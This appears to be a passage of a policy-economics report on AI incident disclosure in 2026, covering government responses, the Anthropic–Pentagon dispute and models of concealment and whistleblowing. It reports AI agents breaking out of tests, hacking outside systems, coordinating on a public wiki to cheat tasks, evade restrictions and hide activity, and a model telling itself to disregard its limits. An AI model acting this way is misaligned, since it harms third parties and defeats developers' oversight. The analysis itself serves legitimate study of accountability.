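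The recommendations are weaker than some headlines suggest. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) says in its headline that Australia will require incident reports, but the recommendation it quotes is that the government should "consider" making them mandatory. The review also asks agencies to "consider options" for changing the criminal law. Accepting this advice would commit the government only to considering the changes. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor. He did not directly answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law.

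Australia can also put pressure on developers more quickly by delaying data center permits, which requires no new law. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both had partners waiting for official approval of very large data centers when news of the breach broke. Policy experts expected planners to pay more attention to whether the companies benefit the community. If a permit were delayed, outsiders would struggle to prove that the breach was the cause.

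### The US accord and the bills planned for January

The United States responded to accusations made over the summer with an agreement that is not legally binding. On September 29, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies' main promises are to set up internal controls and work with an independent outside auditor, whose reports will go to a committee of each company's own board. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said a group of about ten people would oversee it.

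The blame problem helps explain why a government would want such a document. Trump can point to it if a model later causes a disaster, and it doesn't slow down an industry whose spending has helped the economy. The text adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the document as a decision to stay with self-regulation.

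The accord came three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, within days of the Medicare news, and five weeks before the midterm elections. Voters in many places were angry about data centers. Rugaber and colleagues report that the meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, which had several sources.

Democrats won control of Congress in November, and Pandey reports that they plan to introduce many AI bills when they take over in January and to hold hearings with some of the most powerful AI executives. Some Republicans are eager to join them. But Trump could veto the bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

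### How much did single events change?

Press coverage makes it easy to overestimate how much governments have done. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three public lists of AI incidents and classified the reported responses in 6,893 of them. They warn that a response may be only an announced commitment, and that they did not check whether anyone carried it out. The same caution applies to the main government measures since July 2026.

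| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Link to a single event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australian AI law | Planned for 2027 | Weak: the government was preparing it before the breach became public |
| Australian AI regulator | Announced | Unclear: ministers announced it alongside the review of the breach |
| Australian "failure to prevent" crime | Under consideration | Strong: it came from the review of the breach |
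| US accord | Signed, but voluntary | Weak: it followed many accusations and preceded an election |
| US Democrats' bills | Planned for January 2027 | Weak: they depend on the election result |

None of these measures had become law. Australia is the better test because its earlier plans are on record. The Straits Times reports that the government was already calling for tighter regulation and preparing AI laws to start in 2027. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* lists several reviews of how existing rules apply to AI. The government had also warned its agencies that advanced AI would create a "vulnerability storm" by making known weaknesses in their systems more dangerous.

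The breach doesn't seem to have brought the law forward, since ministers were still talking after it about legislating in 2027. But it probably changed what the law will contain. The proposals for quick incident reports and for a crime of failing to prevent harm closely match the facts of the Medicare case. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, likewise treats the breach as support for something Albanese already wanted.

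The US measures are harder to attribute to particular events. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, Coxon's posts and the Medicare case all came within about ten weeks, and each made the next more newsworthy. If any one of them had not happened, an accord would probably still have followed, though perhaps later or with different promises. The elections matter more for the bills, since a party that doesn't control the agenda can't use a scandal to pass legislation.

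### When the government is the accuser

In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, officials made the accusation themselves. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days on February 24, 2026, to drop its limits on using its model for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force it to provide the model without the limits.

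On the afternoon of February 27, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The agencies that run government purchasing and personnel cut off Claude that day, and the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others followed within a week. Many agencies had stopped using Claude before the government explained the danger in writing, in a four-page memorandum dated March 2.

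This exit was faster than any that followed a whistleblower's claim, but it wasn't a run, because the agencies left on the president's orders, regardless of what they thought of Anthropic or expected each other to do. The direct loss was also small. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year, which is about 0.3% of its annualized revenue in the first half of 2026.

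Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic was a much bigger threat. In the global-games model, it raised the cost of staying a customer for any company that also sold to the Pentagon, whatever it thought of Claude. But the announcement went further than the law. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei said that the formal letter covered only Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and that the vast majority of customers were unaffected.

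More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express what it described to the court as "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration, though that work was unrelated to defense. Pentagon contractors began to assess how much they relied on Claude, and many looked for ways to stop. Anthropic estimated that it could lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stood.

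Other customers were calmer. Fortune (2026) reported that Lockheed Martin, the weapons maker, expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any one AI supplier, and that Microsoft's lawyers concluded the company could keep working with Anthropic on non-defense projects. In mid-March, Axios' *Tech companies aren't slowing relationships with Anthropic* (2026) found that major partners and business customers were not changing their contracts, and that Anthropic was earning more than before the dispute.

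Anthropic had reason to tell its customers that little had changed and to tell the court that a great deal might, and both statements could be true. The estimate of billions assumed that the full ban would last, but a judge suspended it on March 26, less than a month after it began. Nobody knows how many contractors would have left if the ban had continued.

The courts have since disagreed, partly because Anthropic had to challenge the Pentagon under two different laws.

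| Court | Date | Ruling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California district court | March 26 | Suspended the measures |
| Washington appeals court | April 8 | Refused to suspend the designation under the second law |
| California district court | August 27 | Found unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism |
| Washington appeals court | September 25 | Upheld the designation under the second law, 2–1 |

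The California judge examined the government's evidence and motive. Government lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Neither side disputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government's only remaining claim was that the company's hostile public statements made it untrustworthy. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private, but the judge found that it had not shown this.

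The Washington judges gave more weight to the secretary's authority over national security. In April, they weighed it against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, the majority held that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might secretly change how Claude behaved, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court was still undecided on November 20. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicts that the court will grant it.

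If officials with a political motive would have accused any company that publicly defied them, the accusation is just as likely when the company is safe as when it is dangerous. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, so by Bayes' rule nobody should change their opinion of Claude because of it. The officials' conduct also suggests that the accusation is weak evidence of danger. Hegseth's order let the Pentagon keep using Claude for up to six months. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the letter, the official who had written the memorandum emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

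A political motive doesn't prove an accusation false, though. A developer could in principle train a model to refuse certain orders without telling the buyer, and a military has good reason to worry about that with every supplier. The Pentagon's evidence was not specific to Anthropic. If officials later find a real flaw in a developer's model, some customers will remember this case and wait for proof. The government may then have to publish evidence it would rather keep secret.

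## Does the threat of a collapse make developers disclose or conceal?

Governments, customers and investors can react only to failures they hear about, and a developer is often the first to know about its own. Suppose Larkfield's engineers discover that its coding agent has copied some customers' files to a public website, and that nobody outside the company has noticed. The managers expect some customers to leave if they find out, which gives the managers reasons both to admit the leak and to keep quiet about it.

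### Two views of the same fear

On the optimistic view, the fear of losing customers makes a company careful. Suppose Larkfield has a 10% chance of such a leak each year, and extra testing costing $1.5 million a year would cut that to 2%. If a leak would cost $20 million in lost business, the testing prevents an average of $1.6 million in losses a year, which is more than it costs. If customers hardly reacted and a leak cost only $5 million, the testing would prevent $400,000 a year, and a company that cared only about money would skip it. Customers can create this incentive without understanding the testing, as long as they leave when something goes wrong.

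Fear can also make a company disclose a problem before others do. If Larkfield announces the leak itself, it can explain the cause and tell customers which files to worry about. If it stays silent and a newspaper reports the leak a year later, customers will also learn that Larkfield hid it. They will wonder what else it has hidden, as investors do when a whistleblower reveals bad news that managers hid.

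The pessimistic view is that the danger of a run leads developers to conceal problems. If Larkfield disclosed a problem in a press release, all its customers would know that the others had heard the news, just as they would after a front-page story. A customer may admire the company's honesty and still cancel because it expects less forgiving customers to do so. If any admission might start a run, managers who want the company to survive will keep quiet. They may also have personal reasons to do so, since an admission hurts this year's bonus and exposure may come after they have changed jobs.

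Concealing the leak also harms people, because customers who don't know about it won't change the passwords in those files, and other developers won't check their own agents for the same fault.

### When does silence pay?

For a company that cares only about money, the choice comes down to three numbers. Let D be what it loses by disclosing the problem, E what it loses if it conceals the problem and somebody exposes it, and p the chance of exposure. Concealment costs p × E on average, so it is cheaper than disclosure when

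p × E < D, which is the same as p < D / E

Suppose disclosing the leak would cost Larkfield $20 million, and exposure would cost $60 million because customers would also punish the cover-up. Concealment then costs less on average if the chance of exposure is below one-third. At a 25% chance, concealment costs an average of $15 million, so the managers keep quiet, but at 50% it costs $30 million, so they disclose the leak.

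The danger of a run can raise D, E or both. Suppose a run would cost Larkfield's owners another $1 billion, and its likelihood depends on how customers learn about the leak.

| Chance of a run after disclosure | Chance of a run after exposure | D | E | Concealment pays if p is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | $20 million | $60 million | 33% |
| 0% | 30% | $20 million | $360 million | 6% |
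| 3% | 30% | $50 million | $360 million | 14% |
| 25% | 30% | $270 million | $360 million | 75% |

The same $1 billion threat can therefore make a company much more open or much more secretive. Developers have the most reason to disclose when they could survive an admission but perhaps not the discovery of a cover-up. A developer so weak that either could destroy it has the most reason to conceal, although its customers need the warning most. One with years of cash has little to fear from a run and is back in the top row of the table.

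A developer that can hide a failure also has less reason to prevent it. In the top row, with a 10% chance of exposure, Larkfield would conceal the leak and lose $6 million on average instead of $20 million. The extra testing would then prevent only $480,000 in losses a year, far less than it costs.

In every row the decision depends on p, the chance that the failure comes out, which managers have to guess. This chance rises with the number of people who know. If each of them has a 1% chance of telling a journalist, the chance that at least one does is about 40% with 50 people and 87% with 200. It is also higher when the failure leaves traces in public or harms someone who will complain. Companies with one secret often have several. If ten hidden incidents each have a 10% chance of coming out, the chance that at least one does is 65%, and people will then start looking for the others.

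### Can customers see through silence?

A developer would gain nothing by hiding a problem if customers took its silence as an admission. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that under some conditions customers will do this, an argument economists call unraveling.

Suppose five developers have run the same safety test. A customer who knew the results would pay them $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20. The developers can keep a result secret, but they can't fake one. If they all keep quiet, customers pay each of them the average, $60. The developers worth $100 and $80 do better by publishing. Customers then know that the silent ones are worth $40 on average, so the developer worth $60 publishes too. That leaves an average of $30, so the one worth $40 publishes, and customers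 can work out that the last one is worth $20.

Dye (1985) showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that this breaks down when customers can't tell whether a company has any news. Suppose half of all developers haven't run the test and are worth $60 on average, while the other half have results spread evenly across the five values. If those with results of $20 and $40 keep quiet, most silent developers are still untested, and silent developers are worth about $51 on average. Developers with results of $60 or more therefore gain by publishing, while those with lower results gain by staying silent because customers can't distinguish them from developers that never ran the test.

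Verrecchia (1983) showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* that unraveling also stops early if disclosure is costly, for example because a published result may help competitors. Suppose all five developers have run the test and publishing costs $15. The three best still publish. But the developer worth $40 would keep only $25 if it published, and it can get $30 by staying silent along with the worst one. Customers know that both silent developers are below average, but not which of them is dangerous.

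AI developers meet both conditions. A detailed account of how an agent escaped from a test could help rivals or attackers, and outsiders can't tell whether a silent developer has anything to report, because sometimes the developer doesn't know either. Michael Dalton, a security engineer at OpenAI, said in a conference talk that staff hadn't realized the company's models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face announced that unknown AI models had hacked it (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI also took weeks to find the Medicare breach. In Dye's model, companies receive news by chance, but a real developer decides how closely to watch its models, and if it doesn't look, it has nothing to disclose.

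People may also be too trusting for unraveling to work. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in laboratory experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it or say nothing, and the other player had to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was more accurate. Revealing the number was free, lying was impossible and everybody knew that the first player had seen the number, so in theory only a player with a 1 would say nothing.

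Players revealed high numbers but often hid low ones. The guessers weren't suspicious enough, and their guesses were on average higher than the hidden numbers, so players gained by hiding low numbers. A corporate buyer with lawyers may be more skeptical than a volunteer playing for small sums, but the buyer also has a much harder problem, because it doesn't know whether there is a number to hide.

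### Why admissions come in clusters

A company that has concealed bad news for months can suddenly have reason to disclose it. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) adds news about the industry to Dye's problem. A company with mildly bad news stays silent while investors assume something better. When bad news arrives about the whole industry, investors lower their opinion of every silent company, and the mildly bad news may now be better than what they assume. In the example above, the developer with a $40 result stays silent while investors value silent developers at $51. If a scandal elsewhere cuts that value to $35, the developer publishes its result. Good industry news slows disclosure.

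Something like this may have happened in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face disclosed its breach on July 16, and OpenAI admitted its part on July 21. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real people and organizations during an AISI test. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI compared the case with OpenAI's.

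Four disclosures in less than three weeks may have explanations other than strategic timing. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that all three of Anthropic's cases involved Irregular, a testing contractor that had wrongly left the models connected to the internet. A social-media company blamed the same contractor for its own case. Irregular said it had resolved the problems and was developing new standards for safe testing. Reading about a rival's breakout also gives a company a reason to search its own records, where it may find old incidents it didn't know about. And AISI has no customers, so it had no reason to time its disclosure strategically.

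### What disclosure and exposure cost outside AI

In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders discovered a withheld attack, and by about 0.7% for disclosed attacks. If these figures are taken as estimates of E and D, concealment has the lower expected loss when the chance of exposure is below about 19%.

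That probably overstates the penalty for hiding, because Amir and colleagues conclude that managers withhold the more severe attacks, which would have hurt the share price even if the company had announced them. They also estimate that managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is a 40% chance that one happened.

Legally required disclosures also seem to cost companies little in most cases. Since 2023, companies listed in the US have had to report a serious cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. In *Impact of cybersecurity incidents on stock prices*, Ostertág and Stanek examined 48 of these filings. Share prices were down by an average of 3.1% after 5 days, 4.4% after 10 and 2.7% after 20. The 20-day average fall is only about 0.3% without four filings by industrial companies, whose shares fell by an average of 29%. Ostertág and Stanek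 warn about such outliers, some of which had other serious business problems at the time.

Research on data breaches suggests that forcing companies to disclose one kind of bad news may make them less open in general. US states adopted laws at different times that require companies to notify people whose data has leaked, so researchers can compare companies before and after. Ostertág and Stanek report that Cao, Phan and Silveri (2024) studied 3,615 listed US companies between 1997 and 2019 and found that these laws increased the risk of a later crash in the share price. *The Unintended Cost of Data Breach Notification Laws* (Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg, 2024) also reports this effect and connects it to managers hoarding bad news.

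In the formula, a notification law could raise D, because a letter to every affected customer is a much more visible admission than a line in an annual report. Managers would then have more reason to avoid confirming a breach. A more encouraging explanation is that the laws exposed breaches that would otherwise have stayed secret, and the shares fell because investors finally heard about them. Researchers also disagree about whether crashes are a good sign of hoarding, which weakens this evidence.

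The best evidence that disclosure makes companies safer comes from mines. A 2010 US law made listed companies that own mines include their safety records in their financial reports. The mine-safety regulator already published those records online, so the law only made them more visible to investors. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with other mines. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the listed companies' mines. Labor productivity also fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that workers were taking more care.

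The mine owners couldn't save money by hiding accidents, so they had to prevent them. The method should work less well for AI incidents until developers agree on what counts as one. A mine owner can't easily hide a broken leg, but a developer may decide that its agent's strange behavior was a research finding rather than an incident.

### What AI companies tell investors

Allmendinger and colleagues studied 1,901 incidents and found that AI companies reported only 33 of them, or 1.7%, in their annual reports. In 950 cases, about half, the company did not mention that type of risk in its filings before the incident or in the first filing after it. In 845 cases, it had warned about the risk beforehand and kept the warning, and in 99 it added a warning only afterward.

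Allmendinger and colleagues sorted risks into 24 types and found that companies had never warned about the relevant type in 50% of incidents. If a warning about any harm from AI counted, that share would be 26%. On the stricter measure, it fell from 68% of incidents in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But many of the new warnings are vague. Meta, for example, listed faults in AI agents as a risk without acknowledging that such faults had already led to an incident.

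The study doesn't measure concealment, though readers could easily mistake its numbers for that. All 1,901 incidents came from public databases that rely heavily on press reports, so a company that leaves one out of its annual report hasn't hidden it, and any incident a company successfully hid can't be in the data. Securities law also doesn't require a huge company to report a chatbot scandal too small to matter to its investors.

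The sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which was not yet listed, though these are the developers most likely to worry about a run. Allmendinger and colleagues also had no data on what the incidents cost, so they can't say whether keeping quiet saved companies money.

### The "wiki incident"

In mid-May 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents began writing on DseWiki, a little-used German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. They used it as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and disguise what they were doing. When the moderator started deleting pages in June, the agents created backups. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks before the public did, and kept it quiet while they dealt with the fallout from the Hugging Face breach (*OpenAI agents hijacked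 German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, 2026).

In late August, two outside researchers found more than 15,000 of the agents' edits while searching the web for signs of AI agents acting without permission. They were Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, points out that nobody had tipped them off and that they had no access to OpenAI's systems. They didn't need access, because about half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and public server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The chance of exposure had been high all along, since the evidence was on somebody else's public website.

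OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters published the story on September 4. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had not disclosed the incident because it was an example of misalignment (an AI system failing to follow its developers' intentions) "similar to the ones we'd shared". It added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases.

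The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* partly defends the company. OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets deadlines of 5 days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for reporting serious harm to people, property or the environment. Messages on a dormant wiki don't fit either category well, and reports under the code go to officials, not the public. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, the European Commission received a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when. No US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

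It is harder to accept that the incident was too ordinary to mention once somebody has asked. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. Silence normally protects a company because outsiders don't know whether it has anything to disclose, but refusing to answer a direct question gives them a reason to suspect that it does.

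Whether anyone at OpenAI tried to limit what the company learned is still disputed. Four people told Reuters that some investigators had wanted to look at the agents' activity more broadly, and that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation and said it had acted in good faith by working with outside experts. A narrow investigation would make exposure less likely, because there would be less to reveal and fewer people able to reveal it. But it would also save time and money, so even if the four people are right, their account doesn't establish why the colleagues resisted.

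The week Reuters published its story, OpenAI launched Astra and warned publicly that the model could sometimes evade human monitoring. Stan thinks OpenAI tends to publish categories of risk and withhold particular cases. That would make sense for a company that feared losing customers, because a general warning reveals little about what has already gone wrong, and any developer can issue the same one.

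The wiki's exposure also led people to look for more. By September 9, Fortune (2026) had reported that outside data tied the agents to other websites. Vanderbilt University's public statistics page showed that agents had requested a single news page tens of thousands of times, leaving their queries and a user's access key in a log anyone could read.

### Developers that publish their own incidents

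OpenAI became more open soon after Reuters exposed it. On September 17, it published a framework for reporting misalignment along with six incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October, it had published 19 incidents. The timing suggests that exposure made the company more willing to disclose. Outsiders were now searching for its agents and employees were talking to reporters, so each remaining secret was more likely to come out.

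But fear of outside researchers can't fully explain what OpenAI published. In one case, a version of Astra in training left notes to itself 27 times, telling itself not to be subservient to people and to disregard its usual limits. In another, agents used an internal software repository called Artifactory as a message board. Nobody searching the web would have found either. OpenAI may have feared leaks from its own staff, or wanted to build credibility for the next time it said it had nothing to report. It may also have meant what it said about transparency.

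The reports are still voluntary. OpenAI chooses which incidents to publish, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that the framework leaves it free to conceal others. The reports are also late. Forlini reports that most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, and that OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them. The latest four all happened in June, and OpenAI didn't know about three of them until August or September. In one that it rated "critical", an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The report doesn't name the website, so outsiders can't ask its owner for an account of what happened.

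Developers that publish more can look worse than their rivals. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists 24 cases of agents misbehaving, all drawn from public documents. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, supplied 21 of them, and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other 3. The difference mainly reflects how many cases each company had described in enough detail to include. A customer who judged the companies by these counts would conclude that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, and would penalize Anthropic for disclosing more.

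When outsiders test a model, its developer may not get to decide whether a problem is disclosed. On July 28, AISI noticed the unsanctioned attacks from its July test, and it reported them a week later in its *Incident Report*. The models had taken 19 actions against outsiders, including trying to put malicious code into an open-source project and creating fake identities, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. It found no resulting harm and said the conditions didn't reflect how customers use Mythos 5. It then searched about 40,000 transcripts of its earlier tests for similar behavior. AISI had little to lose by disclosing the attacks, since it doesn't sell a model.

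Anthropic had something to lose. It replied that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to test AI agents safely. Its later assessment, published in October, called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discussed AISI's case alongside the company's own three, although Anthropic could have said only that the models in all four had been running without their usual cyber safeguards.

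Letting in outside investigators may also lead to further disclosures. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an eight-week investigation of its three incidents. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. But Nolan reports that OpenAI limited the scope of their investigation to roughly the week of the breach and gave them only a few days at its offices. Broader access makes investigators more likely to find other problems, so a developer with much to hide is likely to be reluctant to sign an agreement like Anthropic's.

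### Was openness punished less than exposure?

Two of OpenAI's incidents allow a nearly fair comparison between disclosure by the press and disclosure by the company. In both, its agents used another service as a message board, first a German wiki and then Artifactory. Reuters revealed the wiki incident, and the reaction lasted for days. Reporters questioned the European Commission, Ryan promised hearings if Democrats won the House, and the New York legislator Alex Bores asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. OpenAI revealed the Artifactory incident itself 13 days later, and Forlini covered it in two short paragraphs, as the fifth of six examples.

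Critics of the wiki incident objected to the silence at least as much as to what the agents had done, which supports the idea that exposure carries an extra penalty. But the wiki and Artifactory cases also differed in other ways. The wiki belonged to somebody else, whose moderator had to clean up, while Artifactory was OpenAI's own system. And by the time OpenAI disclosed the Artifactory case, agents leaving each other messages were no longer news.

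OpenAI faced consequences even for severe incidents it disclosed itself. It admitted the Hugging Face breach within days, but 15 states still demanded that it preserve evidence, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating, according to The Next Web. OpenAI also told Australia's government about the Medicare breach, but so late that the delay became part of the complaint. Officials seem to have cared more about the harm and the delay than about whether OpenAI told them itself.

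Public data don't show customers punishing developers for disclosing incidents or for having them exposed. OpenAI's sales growth stalled in the autumn, but a disappointing model explains that better than the German wiki case does. Anthropic reported its three incidents in July and then had the best quarter in its history. For these two developers, fear of a mass loss of customers was probably not the main reason to disclose or to conceal. Hearings, investigations and new laws were more realistic threats, and those depend on politicians.

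Comparing companies that disclosed an incident with those that were caught hiding one leaves out the companies that were never caught, so it overstates the average cost of hiding. Suppose exposure costs a company 3.6% of its value and disclosure costs 0.7%, as in the study of cyberattacks. If outsiders discover one hidden incident in ten, hiding costs 0.36% on average, about half as much as disclosing. If they discover one in four, hiding costs 0.9% on average and disclosing is cheaper.

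## What protects truthful reports and the people who make them?

### The insider's choice

A hidden failure usually comes out only if somebody who knows about it speaks, and the danger of a run gives even honest employees a reason to keep quiet. Suppose a Larkfield engineer who knows about the leaked customer files owns $1 million of the company's shares and is considering telling a newspaper. The engineer sees a 20% chance that the story would start a run and make the shares worthless. There is also a 50% chance that managers would identify and dismiss the engineer, who would lose $300,000 in pay. The engineer's expected loss would be $350,000. Telling an official in confidence, with a 1% chance of a run and a 10% chance of dismissal, would reduce it to $40,000.

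The engineer's colleagues would lose jobs and shares too, and Larkfield's customers might move to a less careful rival. If the engineer can tell only a journalist, they have to choose between staying silent and possibly destroying the company over a fault it could fix in a week. This reason for silence is strongest at weak developers, which also gain the most from concealing their problems.

Employees who report wrongdoing have reason to fear retaliation. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies and found that employees had exposed 17% of them. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties. Some of those companies may have had good reasons, but colleagues deciding whether to speak up will still notice the pattern.

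### Why acting on every report can backfire

Promising to keep a person's name secret doesn't help much if the response to the report reveals who made it. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models an official who relies on an insider's reports to decide when to intervene, and a wrongdoer who can threaten to punish the insider if the official intervenes.

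Suppose the engineer is the only person outside management who knows about Larkfield's leak, and a regulator inspects the company if and only if the engineer reports something. The managers threaten to dismiss the engineer if an inspector ever comes. An inspection would prove that the engineer had talked, so the engineer stays silent. No inspector comes, and the managers never have to carry out their threat.

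Now suppose the regulator inspects 60% of the time after a report and 30% of the time without one. If the managers thought there was a 20% chance that the engineer would report them, an inspection raises their estimate only to one in three. Reporting raises the engineer's risk of dismissal by at most 30 percentage points, whereas before it made dismissal certain. Managers who carry out the threat after every inspection will also sometimes lose a good engineer who had kept quiet. The engineer has less to fear if they don't always carry it out.

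Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that officials who respond too closely to reports end up receiving none. A regulator therefore can't take silence as a good sign, since threats may be keeping people from reporting. If reports rise after a regulator begins random checks, people may simply feel safer reporting.

Ignoring 40% of true warnings about dangerous AI models is hard to defend, and a minister who fears blame would probably not do it. The regulator can instead protect the engineer by inspecting more often when nobody has complained. If it inspects 90% of the time without a report and always after one, an inspection raises the managers' suspicion only from 20% to about 22%. Inspecting this often would cost too much in an industry with thousands of companies, but there are only a few leading AI developers. Audits might also encourage whistleblowing because they make it more likely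 that somebody will listen (Muço, 2019, *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*).

### Do more reports mean more trouble?

Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, argue that a large number of internal reports shows that managers are trying to catch problems early. Customers and investors may instead conclude that the company is badly run, which the paper argues is usually a mistake. The study covered reports that employees of US companies made internally about matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation. According to U4's *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms*, the version published in 2020 found that companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits.

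This correlation doesn't show that reports prevent lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Managers also generally want to hear about theft by their staff, but they may be less pleased to hear that a model has failed a safety test a week before its release, because that report threatens their own plans.

An internal report does little good if managers don't act on it. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent to OpenAI on October 29, 2026. Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives about testing months before the Hugging Face breach. The employees reportedly said that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly. Executives answered that the tests had to move fast so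 that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI hadn't mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August.

On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. If the New York Times account is right, OpenAI might have had time to stop the breach if it had acted on the employees' warning.

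Governments can also pay people to report. Since 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission has given whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies that already faced similar state laws with companies that did not, and estimated that the program cut the chance of accounting fraud at the second group by 12% to 22%. Dyck and colleagues also found a sign that rewards matter. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where a federal law often rewards people who report overcharging the government, and 14% of those in other industries.

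The commission pays only for reports of securities violations, so an engineer who knows that a model is dangerous can earn a reward only if the developer also misled investors. A similar program for AI safety laws would need large penalties. California's law on advanced AI sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, so a 30% reward would be at most $300,000 per violation, less than the Larkfield engineer expected to lose by going to a newspaper.

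### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's outside inquiry. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

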